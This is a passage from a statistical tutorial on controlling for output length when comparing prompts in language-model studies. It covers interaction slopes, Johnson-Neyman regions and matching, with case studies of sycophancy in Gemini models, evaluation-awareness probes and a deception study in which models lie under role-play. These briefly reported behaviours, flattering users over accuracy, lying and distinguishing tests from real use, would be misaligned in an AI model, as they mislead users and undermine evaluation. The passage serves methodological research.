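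Tu and colleagues also hesitate to call the adjusted figure a direct effect. Many measurements lie between birth weight and adult blood pressure, such as weight at one year or adult height, and adjusting for each gives a different "direct effect". The same problem arises with a prompt, which may change the number of paragraphs, hedges or worked examples as well as the number of tokens. An effect "not through length" may still operate through any of those other changes.

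For two prompts tried on the same questions, the analyses answer the following questions.

| Analysis | Question it answers | Main requirement for a causal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | How much does switching the prompt change the measure, by any route? | No filter removes responses unevenly |
| Difference in gains | Does the prompt change how far the reading moves between the baseline and the later token? | The same, with both readings on one scale |
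| Adjusted for the baseline reading | How far apart do responses end up if they start from the same reading? | No unrecorded cause affects both readings |
| Adjusted for output length | How much do responses of equal length differ? | No unrecorded cause affects both length and the measure |

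## When length has a different slope in each condition

The common-slope model gives a single adjusted difference because it assumes that extra tokens change the score at the same rate under every prompt. In the worked example, however, another 100 tokens adds 0.2 to the score under prompt A and 0.4 under prompt B, so the difference between the prompts depends on output length.

### The separate-slopes model

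A separate-slopes model adds one term to the regression:

*y* = *a* + *d* · condition + *b* · length + *c* · condition · length + error

The slope is now *b* under A and *b* + *c* under B. Statisticians call *c* the interaction coefficient. Subtracting one line from the other gives

difference at length *x* = *d* + *cx*

In the worked example, with *x* in hundreds of tokens, B's score minus A's is −0.6 + 0.2*x*. The lines cross at 300 tokens. B's responses score lower than A's below that length and higher above it.

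Software usually prints *d* as the effect of condition, but *d* is the difference at a length of zero, and no response has zero tokens. Researchers can fix this by subtracting a chosen length from every response's length before fitting, which is called centring. Then *d* is the difference at the chosen length. All four rows below come from the same data and make the same predictions, and *c* is 0.2 in each.

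| Length subtracted | Coefficient on condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0.28 |
| 200 tokens (A's mean) | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| 350 tokens (overall mean) | +0.1 | 0.13 |
| 500 tokens (B's mean) | +0.4 | 0.17 |

The first and last coefficients have opposite signs, and both are significant at the 5% level. A reader therefore can't interpret a condition coefficient from this model without knowing where the researchers centred length.

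### Testing for equal slopes

To test whether the slopes differ, researchers fit both models and compare their residual sums of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between the responses and the fitted lines. With two conditions and *N* responses,

*F* = (RSS with a common slope − RSS with separate slopes) ÷ (RSS with separate slopes / (*N* − 4))

*F* is the square of the ratio of *c* to its standard error. In the worked example the standard error is 0.07, so *F* is 8 and the p-value is about 0.005.

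*A Primer on the Johnson-Neyman Technique* (Ji, 2016) shows that a model with a common slope can miss large differences between conditions. It uses a textbook example with 30 people and two kinds of therapy, where sociability is the covariate and aggressiveness is the outcome. The common-slope model finds no significant difference between the therapies (*F* = 2.28, p = 0.14). But the separate slopes are 0.21 and 1.24, and the test for equal slopes gives *F* = 142. According to the separate lines, the least sociable people score 5.7 points higher on aggressiveness under the first therapy than under the second, while people with a sociability score of 10 score 3.6 points lower. The common-slope model averages these opposite differences into a small one.

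A non-significant result from this test doesn't show that the slopes are equal. With 20 responses per condition instead of 100, the test would miss the difference in the worked example about three times in four. Even if the two estimated slopes were identical, the 95% confidence interval for their difference would run from −0.32 to 0.32, so one slope could still be far steeper than the other.

To support a claim of equal slopes, researchers need to decide how large a difference between the slopes would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes it. In the worked example, the mean lengths are 300 tokens apart, so the difference between conditions changes by 3*c* from one mean to the other. Keeping that change below 0.1 requires *c* to be within 0.033 of zero. Showing this would take about 1,700 responses per condition, even if the estimate of *c* were exactly zero. Few studies can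 collect that many, so it makes more sense to fit separate slopes by default. In the worked example, this doesn't reduce precision at the overall mean length, where the standard error is 0.13 with either a shared slope or separate slopes.

Sometimes the responses in one condition vary too little in length to estimate a slope. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* compares responses to three prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning, for a direct answer, or just for the task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of length for direct answers were both five or six tokens, depending on the software, while the median step-by-step response had between 372 and 1,908. For each feature, the researchers fitted one line against the logarithm of length across all three conditions and subtracted it. That line can't be checked within the direct answers,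 and it depends heavily on the gap between them and the other responses. The subtraction was meant to remove spurious signal, and it did remove most of it on simple control tasks that need no reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have removed variation that comes from reasoning.

### What the common slope averages

In the worked example, the common-slope answer of 0.10 matches the difference at the overall mean length. That happens only because the two conditions have the same number of responses and the same spread of lengths. In general, the common slope is a weighted average of the two slopes, and each condition's weight is its number of responses times the variance of their lengths. If *w* is A's share of the total weight, then

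common-slope difference = *w* × (difference at B's mean length) + (1 − *w*) × (difference at A's mean length)

Here *w* is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.10.

Responses to A add weight to the difference at B's lengths, which is the reverse of what one might expect. *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) proves a general version of this result for any number of covariates. When most responses come from A, the common slope is close to A's slope, so the model in effect extends A's line to B's mean length and measures the gap there. The table shows how the worked example changes when the numbers of responses change and the lines stay the same.

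| Responses to A and B | Common slope | Common-slope difference | Difference averaged over all responses' lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 100 and 300 | 0.35 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

Słoczyński found an extreme case in a well-known study of a job training programme, where participants made up 1.1% of the sample. The common-slope regression estimated that training raised earnings by $794. This was close to the separate-slopes estimate for participants, $796, but far from the separate-slopes average for the whole sample, −$4,930. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a milder example, in which remote postings made up 13% of job advertisements but received 81% of the weight.

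Prompt studies usually have equal numbers of responses in each condition, but the spread of lengths often differs because prompts that produce longer responses also tend to produce more varied lengths. If B's lengths had a standard deviation of 300 tokens and A's stayed at 100, B would have nine times A's weight in the common slope. The common slope would then be 0.38 and the adjusted difference −0.14, even though the regression line within each condition would be unchanged.

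With separate slopes, researchers can choose which lengths to average the difference between conditions over. Because the difference is linear in length, its average over any set of responses is its value at their mean length. The average difference is −0.2 over A's lengths and +0.4 over B's. For an application whose answers average 250 tokens, it is −0.1. The same formula gives +0.8 for answers averaging 700 tokens, but A's responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, so that figure is pure extrapolation.

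### Lin's estimator

Many experimenters fit a separate slope for each group and centre the covariate at its overall mean, a method associated with Winston Lin. David Freedman had shown that regression adjustment can make the results of a randomised experiment less precise. In response, Lin (2012) proved in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* that this cannot happen in large samples if each group has its own slope, even if the true relationship is curved.

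Lin explains the method with a survey problem. A researcher wants the average area of a plant's leaves. Weighing a leaf is faster than measuring its area, so the researcher weighs every leaf but measures only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, their mean area is probably too low, and the researcher can use a regression of area on weight to estimate how much to add. In an experiment, each group is like the sample of measured leaves. The researcher uses each group's own slope to adjust its mean outcome to the overall mean of the covariate, then subtracts one adjusted mean from the other.

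A common slope can adjust poorly when the groups differ in size. In Lin's example, the slopes are 10 and 2. With equal groups, the common slope of 6 corrects one group too little and the other too much, and the errors cancel. If the group with slope 10 is nine times larger and its covariate mean is one unit below the overall mean, the correct adjustment adds 28 to the difference between groups, but the common slope adds about 92. In a simulation with three-quarters of the subjects in one group and slopes of opposite sign, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a common slope and 0.081 with separate slopes.

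Lin's proof assumes that the treatment does not affect the covariate. Measuring a leaf's area, for example, doesn't change its weight, so the overall mean weight is a fixed value to adjust to. Random assignment then makes the groups' covariate means differ only by chance, so the raw, common-slope and separate-slopes estimates all approach the same average effect as the sample grows, and adjustment only reduces the noise.

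Output length breaks this assumption. In the worked example, the raw difference would stay near 1.0 and Lin's estimate near 0.10 however many responses the researchers collected, because the two figures estimate different quantities. The overall mean is 350 tokens only because the two prompts have equal numbers of responses, and it would fall to 275 with three times as many responses to A. Lin's formula still describes the gap between the lines at 350 tokens, but Lin's theorem doesn't justify calling that gap the effect of the prompt. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment*, a guide for field experimenters, includes a simulation where the true effect is 1 but the estimate averages 0.54 after adjusting for a covariate that the treatment raises.

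Lin's method suits covariates that the prompt cannot affect, such as a question's difficulty under a neutral prompt. If every question appears under both prompts, the covariate has the same mean in each condition, so the adjustment leaves the raw difference unchanged. The interaction coefficient still shows whether the prompt's effect varies with difficulty.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an interaction of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 835 people to read political texts from one of five sources and measured their attitudes before and after. They rejected equal slopes on initial attitude (*F* = 5.33), so they reported the differences between sources at low, medium and high initial attitudes. A model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than its predecessor, trained only on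 conspiracy texts, by 0.146, 0.075 and 0.019 respectively. The difference at medium initial attitude nearly equals the raw difference of 0.076, as expected when random assignment has balanced the covariate. Researchers can report differences at several output lengths in the same way, but they can't expect any of them to match the raw difference.

### Why the slopes differ in language models

The simplest reason for unequal slopes is that the extra tokens in longer responses contain different kinds of text under different prompts. A longer response may contain more doubts under "reflect carefully", which would raise an uncertainty probe's mean score, but may just list more facts under "be brief". Han's experiment with assigned lengths found a similar difference in outputs, where the gap in financial warnings appeared only at the longer targets.

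Pooling can produce unequal slopes even when the text is equivalent. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum rises by 0.24 standard deviations between 100 and 200 tokens, but by only 0.07 between 400 and 500. If one prompt produces responses in the first range and another in the second, their slopes will differ even though both follow the same curve. The interaction coefficient then measures the curve's shape rather than a difference between the prompts. If refitting with the logarithm of length removes the interaction, curvature is the likelier explanation.

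A limit on generated tokens also distorts the slope. If most of a condition's responses stop at a cap of, say, 512 tokens, they all have the same length, so the slope mostly reflects the difference between them and the few that finished earlier. The two groups' prompts may differ in difficulty, and the cut-off responses also lack a conclusion.

### Attention heads that seemed to track length

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. Researchers give a model a persona that encourages it to choose between groups, then ask it questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They label a response unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. They score each head on each response by how far its output points in the direction of the activations at the start of the response. Heads that score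 high on unfair responses but not on fair ones are supposed to carry the bias, and the researchers switch them off.

Refusing usually takes more words than choosing. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, unfair responses averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105. Alam therefore built two maps of the model's 784 heads from the same scores. The fairness map recorded how much higher each head scored on unfair responses than on fair ones, and the length map recorded how much higher it scored on long responses than on short ones, ignoring the labels. Across heads, the maps had a correlation of −0.950, so heads that scored higher on unfair responses tended to score lower on long ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the correlation was −0.768. These results and several further checks on the existing responses made it look as though the method had found heads that respond to short answers.

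Length and the label divided the responses in almost the same way, so adjusting for length would have removed most of the contrast between fair and unfair. Alam collected new responses instead. The original data came from two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning. Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two new prompts. The verbose prompt asked it to state its choice and then explain in detail, which produced long unfair responses. The terse prompt asked for one short sentence, which produced short fair responses. Both combinations had been rare in the original data. Alam kept the ten heads that the method had selected and correlated their score with length and with the label under each prompt.

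| Prompt | Correlation with unfair label | Correlation with length | Labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | +0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Direct answer | +0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Verbose | +0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Step by step | +0.615 | +0.224 | 40 |

Across all responses, the score's correlation with length is −0.758, stronger than under any single prompt. Like a pooled slope, a pooled correlation mixes variation within prompts with variation between them. Average response length varied about 38-fold across the prompts, so the differences between prompts dominated. The prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score. Length and the label together explained 52%, and adding the prompt raised this to 78%. Using the pooled slope to "control for length" when comparing these four prompts would have subtracted much of the difference between them.

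Length explained only 1% of the score's variance under the terse prompt, which Alam regards as decisive. But those responses averaged 10 tokens with a standard deviation of 5.6, and an effect that builds up over hundreds of tokens would hardly show over so narrow a range, because a correlation equals the slope times the spread of lengths divided by the spread of scores. The score's correlation with the label is more informative. The score still separated unfair responses from fair ones when length barely varied, so differences in length cannot be the whole explanation.

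Alam also argues that length could not produce the order of the prompts' effects on the score. After adjustment for length, the effects were strongly positive for the terse prompt (about 10 tokens) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384), and strongly negative for the verbose prompt (about 165). This rules out a straight-line effect of length but not a curved one. If the score falls quickly over the first few dozen tokens and then levels off, a straight line fitted to length will be too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which would produce the same pattern of positive and negative effects. Levelling off is plausible because Alam computed the score from at most the first 64 tokens of each response.

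The positive correlation under the step-by-step prompt deserves little weight. It is based on 40 responses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.50, and the generation cap cut some responses short. Still, the correlations under the direct and terse prompts are enough to show that −0.758 does not describe the relationship within a single prompt.

These results don't show that the heads represent fairness, because the heads may respond to the names of social groups instead. Under the terse prompt, whether a response was labelled unfair matched whether it named a social group in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule looks for group names. The prompt's contribution is also unclear, since the four prompts differ in wording, in where the instruction appears and in the format they ask for. Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would track length, and reports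 that two of the four specific predictions failed.

### Sycophancy in Gemini models

Slopes can differ between types of question as well as between prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. It measured outputs, not activations, and used language models to score each response from 1 to 5. In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer ones were slightly more sycophantic, with a correlation of +0.178. The correlation was +0.548 for questions in which users claimed authority to support a false statement, and +0.510 for requests for help with unethical acts. It was −0.163 for demands for praise, because the most sycophantic responses to those were short and effusive.

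Keough did not control for length and could not tell whether the judges gave long responses higher scores because of their length or because flattery takes more words. The negative correlation in the praise category suggests that a preference for length doesn't fully explain the scores, although such a preference could exist and be outweighed in that category. Either way, a single positive slope would adjust the praise scores in the wrong direction, lowering those of long responses, which were already less sycophantic, and raising those of the short, gushing ones.

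## Johnson-Neyman regions: at which lengths the conditions differ

The two lines in the worked example cross at 300 tokens, and near that length the gap between them is too small to tell from noise. In 1936, Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published a procedure for finding the covariate values at which two fitted lines differ significantly. Here the covariate is output length, and the range of lengths the procedure finds is called the Johnson-Neyman region.

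### Finding the boundaries

The procedure has four steps. Length *x* is in hundreds of tokens, as before.

1. Write the difference between the two lines at length *x*. In the worked example this is −0.6 + 0.2*x*.
2. Write the variance of that difference. Each line is most certain at its own condition's mean length, and its variance grows with the squared distance from there. With 100 responses per condition, mean lengths of 2 and 5, and a standard deviation of 0.5 around the lines, the variance is 0.0025 × [2 + (*x* − 2)² + (*x* − 5)²].
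3. Set the squared difference equal to the variance times the squared critical value. For a 5% test with 196 degrees of freedom the critical value is 1.97, and its square is 3.89.
4. Collect the terms and solve the quadratic, which here is 0.02056*x*² − 0.1039*x* + 0.0586 = 0.

The solutions are 0.65 and 4.41, or about 65 and 440 tokens. B scores significantly lower than A below the first boundary and significantly higher above the second.

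Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, give the variance in a more general form:

variance at length *x* = Var(*d*) + 2*x* · Cov(*d*, *c*) + *x*² · Var(*c*)

Here *d* is the coefficient on condition and *c* is the interaction coefficient. The procedure needs only these two coefficients, their variances and their covariance, so it also works with models that allow for repeated questions. Bauer and Curran extended it to multilevel models in 2005, and the R package *interactions* now applies it to some of these models.

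Accounting for repeated questions can eliminate the region of significance. Suppose each condition's 100 responses in the worked example were ten samples from each of ten questions, and that accounting for this made every standard error 50% larger. The conditions would then not differ significantly at any length.

### What the region can look like

The region's location depends on whether the slopes differ significantly. If they do, the conditions differ significantly at lengths outside the two boundaries, as in the worked example. They never differ significantly at every length between the boundaries, because lines with different slopes cross somewhere, and the difference there is zero. If the slopes do not differ significantly, the conditions differ significantly either between two boundaries or nowhere. The conditions cannot differ significantly at every conceivable length, but they can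 at every length in the data if both boundaries fall outside the observed range.

A boundary marks the length at which the estimated difference becomes or stops being significant, not the length at which a difference begins or ends. Suppose B scored 0.40 higher than A at 350 tokens and the gap grew by 0.05 per 100 tokens, with everything else as in the worked example. The difference would be significant between about 200 and 735 tokens. The estimated gap is larger at 735 tokens (0.59) than at 350, but it stops being significant there because the lines are too uncertain at that length.

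The boundaries also depend on sample size. With ten times as many responses, the same two lines as in the worked example would differ significantly below about 255 tokens and above about 340. A finding such as "the prompts diverge at 440 tokens" therefore partly reflects how much data the study collected.

### Both regions rest on extrapolation

The table shows the worked example at six lengths. The last two columns give the expected number of responses within 50 tokens of each length, assuming lengths are roughly normally distributed.

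| Length in tokens | B minus A | 95% interval at that length | Responses from A | Responses from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −0.99 to −0.01 | 14 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.2 | −0.53 to 0.13 | 38 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.26 | 24 | 6 |
| 400 | +0.2 | −0.06 to 0.46 | 6 | 24 |
| 500 | +0.4 | 0.07 to 0.73 | 1 | 38 |
| 600 | +0.6 | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0 | 24 |

Only about one A response in 100 is longer than 440 tokens, and practically no B response is shorter than 65. In each significant region, one condition's score is therefore extrapolated from its fitted line. At the lengths that both conditions share, roughly 300 to 400 tokens, the difference is not significant. This doesn't show that the conditions have the same score there, since the interval at 400 tokens includes a difference of 0.46.

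The ratio of the difference to its standard error peaks at 1,000 tokens, five standard deviations beyond B's mean length. There are no data at that length, so the evidence for a difference there depends on both lines staying straight to that point, which the data cannot confirm. If they do, the peak is legitimate, because a difference in slope becomes easier to detect further out.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a published study of whether authorisation by the UN Security Council raises American support for military action. The study reported a larger effect when the Council's preferences were far from those of the United States. But the authorised cases lay in a narrow range of preferences, and six of them produced almost all of the slope.

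### Scanning many lengths

The 95% intervals in the table are pointwise, so each has a 5% error rate at a single length chosen in advance. A Johnson-Neyman analysis tests every length at once, which gives it more chances of a false positive. If the two lines in the worked example were identical, a search from 0 to 700 tokens would still find a significant difference at some length about 14% of the time, and a search from 300 to 400 tokens would find one about 7.5% of the time.

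Esarey and Sumner (2018), in *Marginal Effects in Interaction Models*, described this problem in political science, where researchers often plot an effect against a third variable and look for places where the interval excludes zero. They showed that the false positive rate can be many times larger or smaller than the nominal one. Their 2021 corrigendum corrected substantial errors in the paper. The pointwise method produces too many false positives when researchers test several hypotheses separately, but it is appropriate when their claim requires every test to succeed. A researcher who predicted in advance that B would score lower at 50 tokens and higher at 500, and required both results, would not need a correction, but one who searched for any difference would.

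Richard Potthoff proposed a stricter region in 1964. Teresa Johnson (2016), in *Violation of the homogeneity of regression slopes assumption in ANCOVA*, explains that researchers can be at least 95% confident that the groups differ at all points in this region simultaneously. To calculate it, researchers replace the squared critical value with twice the critical value of *F* for 2 and *N* − 4 degrees of freedom. In the worked example, this raises the value from 3.89 to 6.08. The upper boundary moves from 440 to about 510 tokens and the lower one to −228, so the lower region disappears.

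That tutorial's instructions mistakenly use the sum of the squared covariate values where the formula needs the sum of squared deviations from each group's mean. In the worked example, this mistake would put the boundaries at about 205 and 405 tokens and bring back a lower region that the correct calculation removes.

Potthoff's method protects against false positives at every length from minus infinity to infinity, which is more than most studies need. Liu and colleagues instead use a bootstrap to build a band for a range chosen in advance, which makes the band narrower. They resample the data many times, refit the model each time, and widen the pointwise intervals until 95% of the resampled curves lie entirely inside them. For 300 to 400 tokens in the worked example, a difference would have to be about 2.15 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 1.97 for a single length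 and 2.47 for Potthoff's method.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Esarey and Sumner's software does this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or, for dependent tests, the more cautious Benjamini-Yekutieli version. Controlling this rate is more suitable for finding lengths worth studying further than for supporting a claim about one particular length.

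### Scanning layers and heads as well

Activation studies often repeat the same analysis at every layer or attention head. If the prompts had no effect on the lines at any layer, the pointwise method with a search from 0 to 700 tokens would still produce about seven false regions on average in a model with 48 layers. Testing the 784 heads in Alam's study of Qwen the same way would produce about 110. Potthoff's method corrects for the number of lengths, which reduces these averages to at most about two and 39, but it doesn't correct for the number of layers or heads.

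The simplest further correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of layers or heads. Combined with Potthoff's method, this requires a difference of about 3.8 standard errors for 48 layers and 4.5 for 784 heads. The largest difference in the worked example is 2.9 standard errors, so the example would have no significant region in either search.

Dividing the error rate is conservative because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and tend to give similar results. Researchers could extend the bootstrap band to cover every layer as well as every length. If they resample whole questions and keep all the layers of a response together, the band accounts for the similarity between layers. The correction is unnecessary if they choose one layer in advance or select it using a separate set of questions.

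### One curve can look like two lines

When the score follows the same curve under both prompts, the straight lines fitted to it have different slopes, which also creates false boundaries. If the score were 0.05*x*² under both prompts, with the lengths and noise of the worked example, the fitted slopes would be about 0.2 and 0.5. The procedure would typically report that B scores lower below about 255 tokens and higher above about 445, although the prompt makes no difference at any length.

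The worked example has this same pattern, and a shared curve is a serious alternative explanation there. A quadratic curve with slopes of 0.2 at 200 tokens and 0.4 at 500 predicts a raw gap of 0.9 between the conditions. The actual gap is 1.0, which is less than one standard error from the prediction. The data are therefore consistent with either two prompts with different slopes or two prompts on one curve.

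Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) described this kind of false interaction in large psychological datasets. In *Interacting With Curves* (2024), Simonsohn argues that it is common and that the false positive rate for an interaction can reach 100% in realistic situations.

The usual checks begin with plots. Liu and colleagues recommend plotting the raw data separately for each condition, and drawing a histogram of the covariate for each condition beneath the plot of the estimated difference. They also use a binning estimator, which divides the covariate's range into three parts and estimates the difference at the middle of each. In the worked example, the cuts would fall near 240 and 460 tokens. The shortest third would contain about 66 responses from A and at most one from B, and the longest third would be the reverse. Only the middle third, with about 33 from each, would allow a comparison, and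 its estimate at 350 tokens would be 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.17.

A third check is a kernel estimator, which fits a separate regression around each length and gives more weight to responses close to that length. Its intervals widen sharply where one condition has few responses, while the linear model's intervals can stay misleadingly narrow. Liu and colleagues saw this contrast in data on how often members of the US Congress mention the president. When they trimmed the sample to cases where either type of legislator was reasonably likely, the linear and kernel results became more alike. Trimming the sample does more than shortening the plot, which leaves the fitted line dependent on responses outside the plotted range.

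In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn objects that the binning estimator still fits a straight line within each bin, so curvature can bias it too. In several of his simulated scenarios, its false positive rate exceeded 70%. Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* that he never defined the effect he wanted to estimate and compared their methods with the wrong benchmark. They maintain that the kernel estimator recovers the correct effect if there are enough data and each local regression covers a small enough range.

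Serrano-Serrat (2026) shows in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* that the two sides are partly answering different questions. If each extra hot day harms health more than the last, and poor people face more hot days, then one more hot day harms poor people more on average, even though it may harm rich and poor people equally at the same exposure. Both comparisons are meaningful, but a linear model can get both wrong when the relationship between heat and health is curved.

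The first comparison measures how much the score changes with extra tokens at the lengths each prompt usually produces. The second tests whether the association between extra tokens and the score differs between prompts at the same length. A claim that a prompt changes how activations vary with length requires the second comparison, so Simonsohn's objection matters here. He recommends generalised additive models, which estimate the shape of each curve from the data. His R function interprobe uses one by default to draw a Johnson-Neyman curve. However, a flexible model cannot replace the missing A responses at 500 tokens.

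### Realised and assigned lengths

Liu and colleagues define a moderator, the third variable in these analyses, as something the treatment does not affect. The prompt affects realised output length, so a region over realised length only describes where the scores differ. Better overlap, a simultaneous band or a well-fitted curve would not justify interpreting those differences as effects of the prompt.

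A region over question difficulty, measured under a neutral prompt, identifies the questions for which the prompt has a detectable average effect, but it doesn't show that difficulty causes the effect to vary. Hainmueller and colleagues call that stronger claim causal moderation and note that it typically requires random or nearly random variation in the moderator as well as in the treatment.

Assigning target lengths at random provides that variation. The difference between conditions at each target is then an effect of the prompt under that length instruction, and a change in this difference between targets is an effect of the instruction.

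Assigning target lengths also ensures that the conditions overlap in target length. Suppose researchers spread 100 responses per condition evenly over targets from 100 to 600 tokens, and the two lines from the worked example described the average score at each target. The pointwise boundaries would fall near 210 and 370 tokens, and Potthoff's near 175 and 390. Both conditions would have responses on either side of every boundary. If researchers use only a few targets, they can also compare the conditions at each one without assuming a straight line.

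### What to report

A plot of the difference against length should show the pointwise and simultaneous bands, with the length distributions of both conditions underneath. It should mark the range in which both conditions have a reasonable number of responses, and shade or omit lengths outside it. Researchers should also state how many responses each condition has inside every region they report as significant, whether length is realised or assigned, and how many layers, heads and measures they searched.

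Default software settings do not always show clearly where the conditions overlap in length. The interactions package highlights the observed range of the moderator and by default extends the plot one standard deviation beyond it on each side, but that range is pooled across conditions. In the worked example, 500 tokens would count as observed because B has many responses there, although A has almost none.

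## Matching, padding and reading before the output starts

Regression gives an estimate at 500 tokens even when one condition has almost no responses that long. Researchers can avoid this extrapolation by comparing only responses of similar length, padding or cutting texts to equal length, having the model write the same text under every prompt, or recording activations before it writes anything. Each method can remove differences in token count, but the conditions may still differ in other ways, such as how hard the questions are or how much the model plans to write. Some methods also introduce new differences.

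### Matching and weighting by length

In the simplest form of matching, researchers pair responses of nearly the same length from the two conditions, discard any left unpaired, and average the activation differences within pairs. In coarsened exact matching, they group responses into bins by length, drop any bin with responses from only one condition, and weight the remaining responses so that each bin counts as much in one condition as in the other.

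Overlap weighting keeps every response but gives some less weight. Researchers estimate *e*, the probability that a response of a given length came from condition B, then weight each A response by *e* and each B response by 1 − *e*. Responses whose length is common in the other condition count most, and the two weighted length distributions become the same.

These methods don't assume a particular curve relating score to length, but they use far less of the data. The table shows how they apply to the worked example, where responses average 200 tokens under prompt A and 500 under prompt B.

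| Method | Responses used per condition | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-slope regression | 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Exact matching | about 13 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Overlap weights | equivalent to about 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A single bin, 300 to 400 tokens | about 14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The A responses in the bin average 338 tokens and the B responses 362, and this 24-token gap raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.17. Narrower bins would reduce the error but leave fewer responses in each.

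All four estimates are for responses of around 350 tokens, so matching compares A's longest responses with B's shortest. If question difficulty accounts for half the variation in length within each condition, a typical 350-token response to A comes from a question about 1.1 standard deviations harder than average, and a typical one to B comes from a question about 1.1 standard deviations easier than average.

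Breaugh and Arnold's *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* uses simulations to highlight three limitations of matching, all of which appear in the worked example. One is what they call "systematic unmatching". Pairing the responses on length has made them differ more in difficulty. Another is regression toward different means. If researchers sampled new responses to the matched questions, A's would average about 275 tokens and B's about 425, because the unusual lengths of the matched responses were partly chance. The third is limited generalisability, since the matched responses represent neither prompt's usual output.

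Matching on realised length also has the same post-treatment problem as regressing on it. In the earlier example, where the prompt had no effect on the measure but regression on length estimated an effect of −0.5, exact matching also gives −0.5. Pairing responses to the same question would remove the difference in difficulty, but if the lengths of the two responses are independent, only one or two questions in 100 in the worked example would have responses within 25 tokens of each other.

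Grouping questions by response length is easier, but it doesn't match length across conditions. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* reports a "length-matched" analysis of 50 school mathematics problems, which the researchers split into thirds by the length of each model's step-by-step response. Their score for hidden reasoning was positive in all six groups (three for each of two models) and significant in five, so the result did not come only from problems with long solutions. But the researchers used only the step-by-step responses to form the groups, so the direct answers in the comparison could still be much shorter.

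### An evaluation-awareness probe with matched prompt lengths

Matching by length is more reliable for prompts than for outputs, because the model cannot change the length of its prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used matching to study probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user messages, which differ in length. In Devbunova's data, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user message 113.

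Devbunova removed this difference by histogram matching, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drawing the same number of user messages from each bin. This left 1,076 prompts in each class, with closely aligned lengths. Devbunova then trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last prompt token. At layer 24, the probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user messages as evaluation.

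The probe was mostly responding to format, a much larger difference between the classes that matching on length had not removed. When Devbunova had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. It labelled almost none as evaluation when the rewrite only made the tone academic. It also missed every one of the conversational test prompts from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark.

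Devbunova then trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly classified all the conversational tests. But the length matching covered only the original two sets. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the conversational tests were shorter than the user messages, so evaluation prompts were shorter in both formats. The new probe may have used length, or features peculiar to MuTual, as well as any representation of being tested.

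Researchers can also write prompts in matched pairs from the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 such pairs. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and approximate length, but one is framed as a test and the other as a request for help. This equalises format too, and researchers don't have to discard anything. But some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark, so the probe may detect that wording and miss tests that aren't identified as tests.

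### Padding prompts with filler

Instead of selecting texts of equal length, researchers can add filler to the shorter ones. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this in a study of deception. Nyoma asked models factual questions either directly or within a role-play that called for a false answer, and kept the facts that a model knew but lied about. The activation measure was residual rank, averaged over layers:

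residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values ÷ sum of all singular values)

The singular values measure how far the token vectors extend in each of their main directions, so a high residual rank means that eight directions capture less of the variation. Longer prompts tend to have a higher residual rank because they have more token vectors, and the role-play prompts were longer.

To control for this, Nyoma repeated the token sequence "Note:" before each honest prompt until it had as many tokens as the matching role-play prompt. The table shows the results for 20 geography questions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

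| | Honest | Lie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 |
| Honest prompts padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 |

The lie had the higher residual rank on all 20 questions, with or without padding. Nyoma concludes that the gap reflects deception rather than length. But padding removed about a quarter of the gap, and there are two reasons to doubt that the rest is due to deception.

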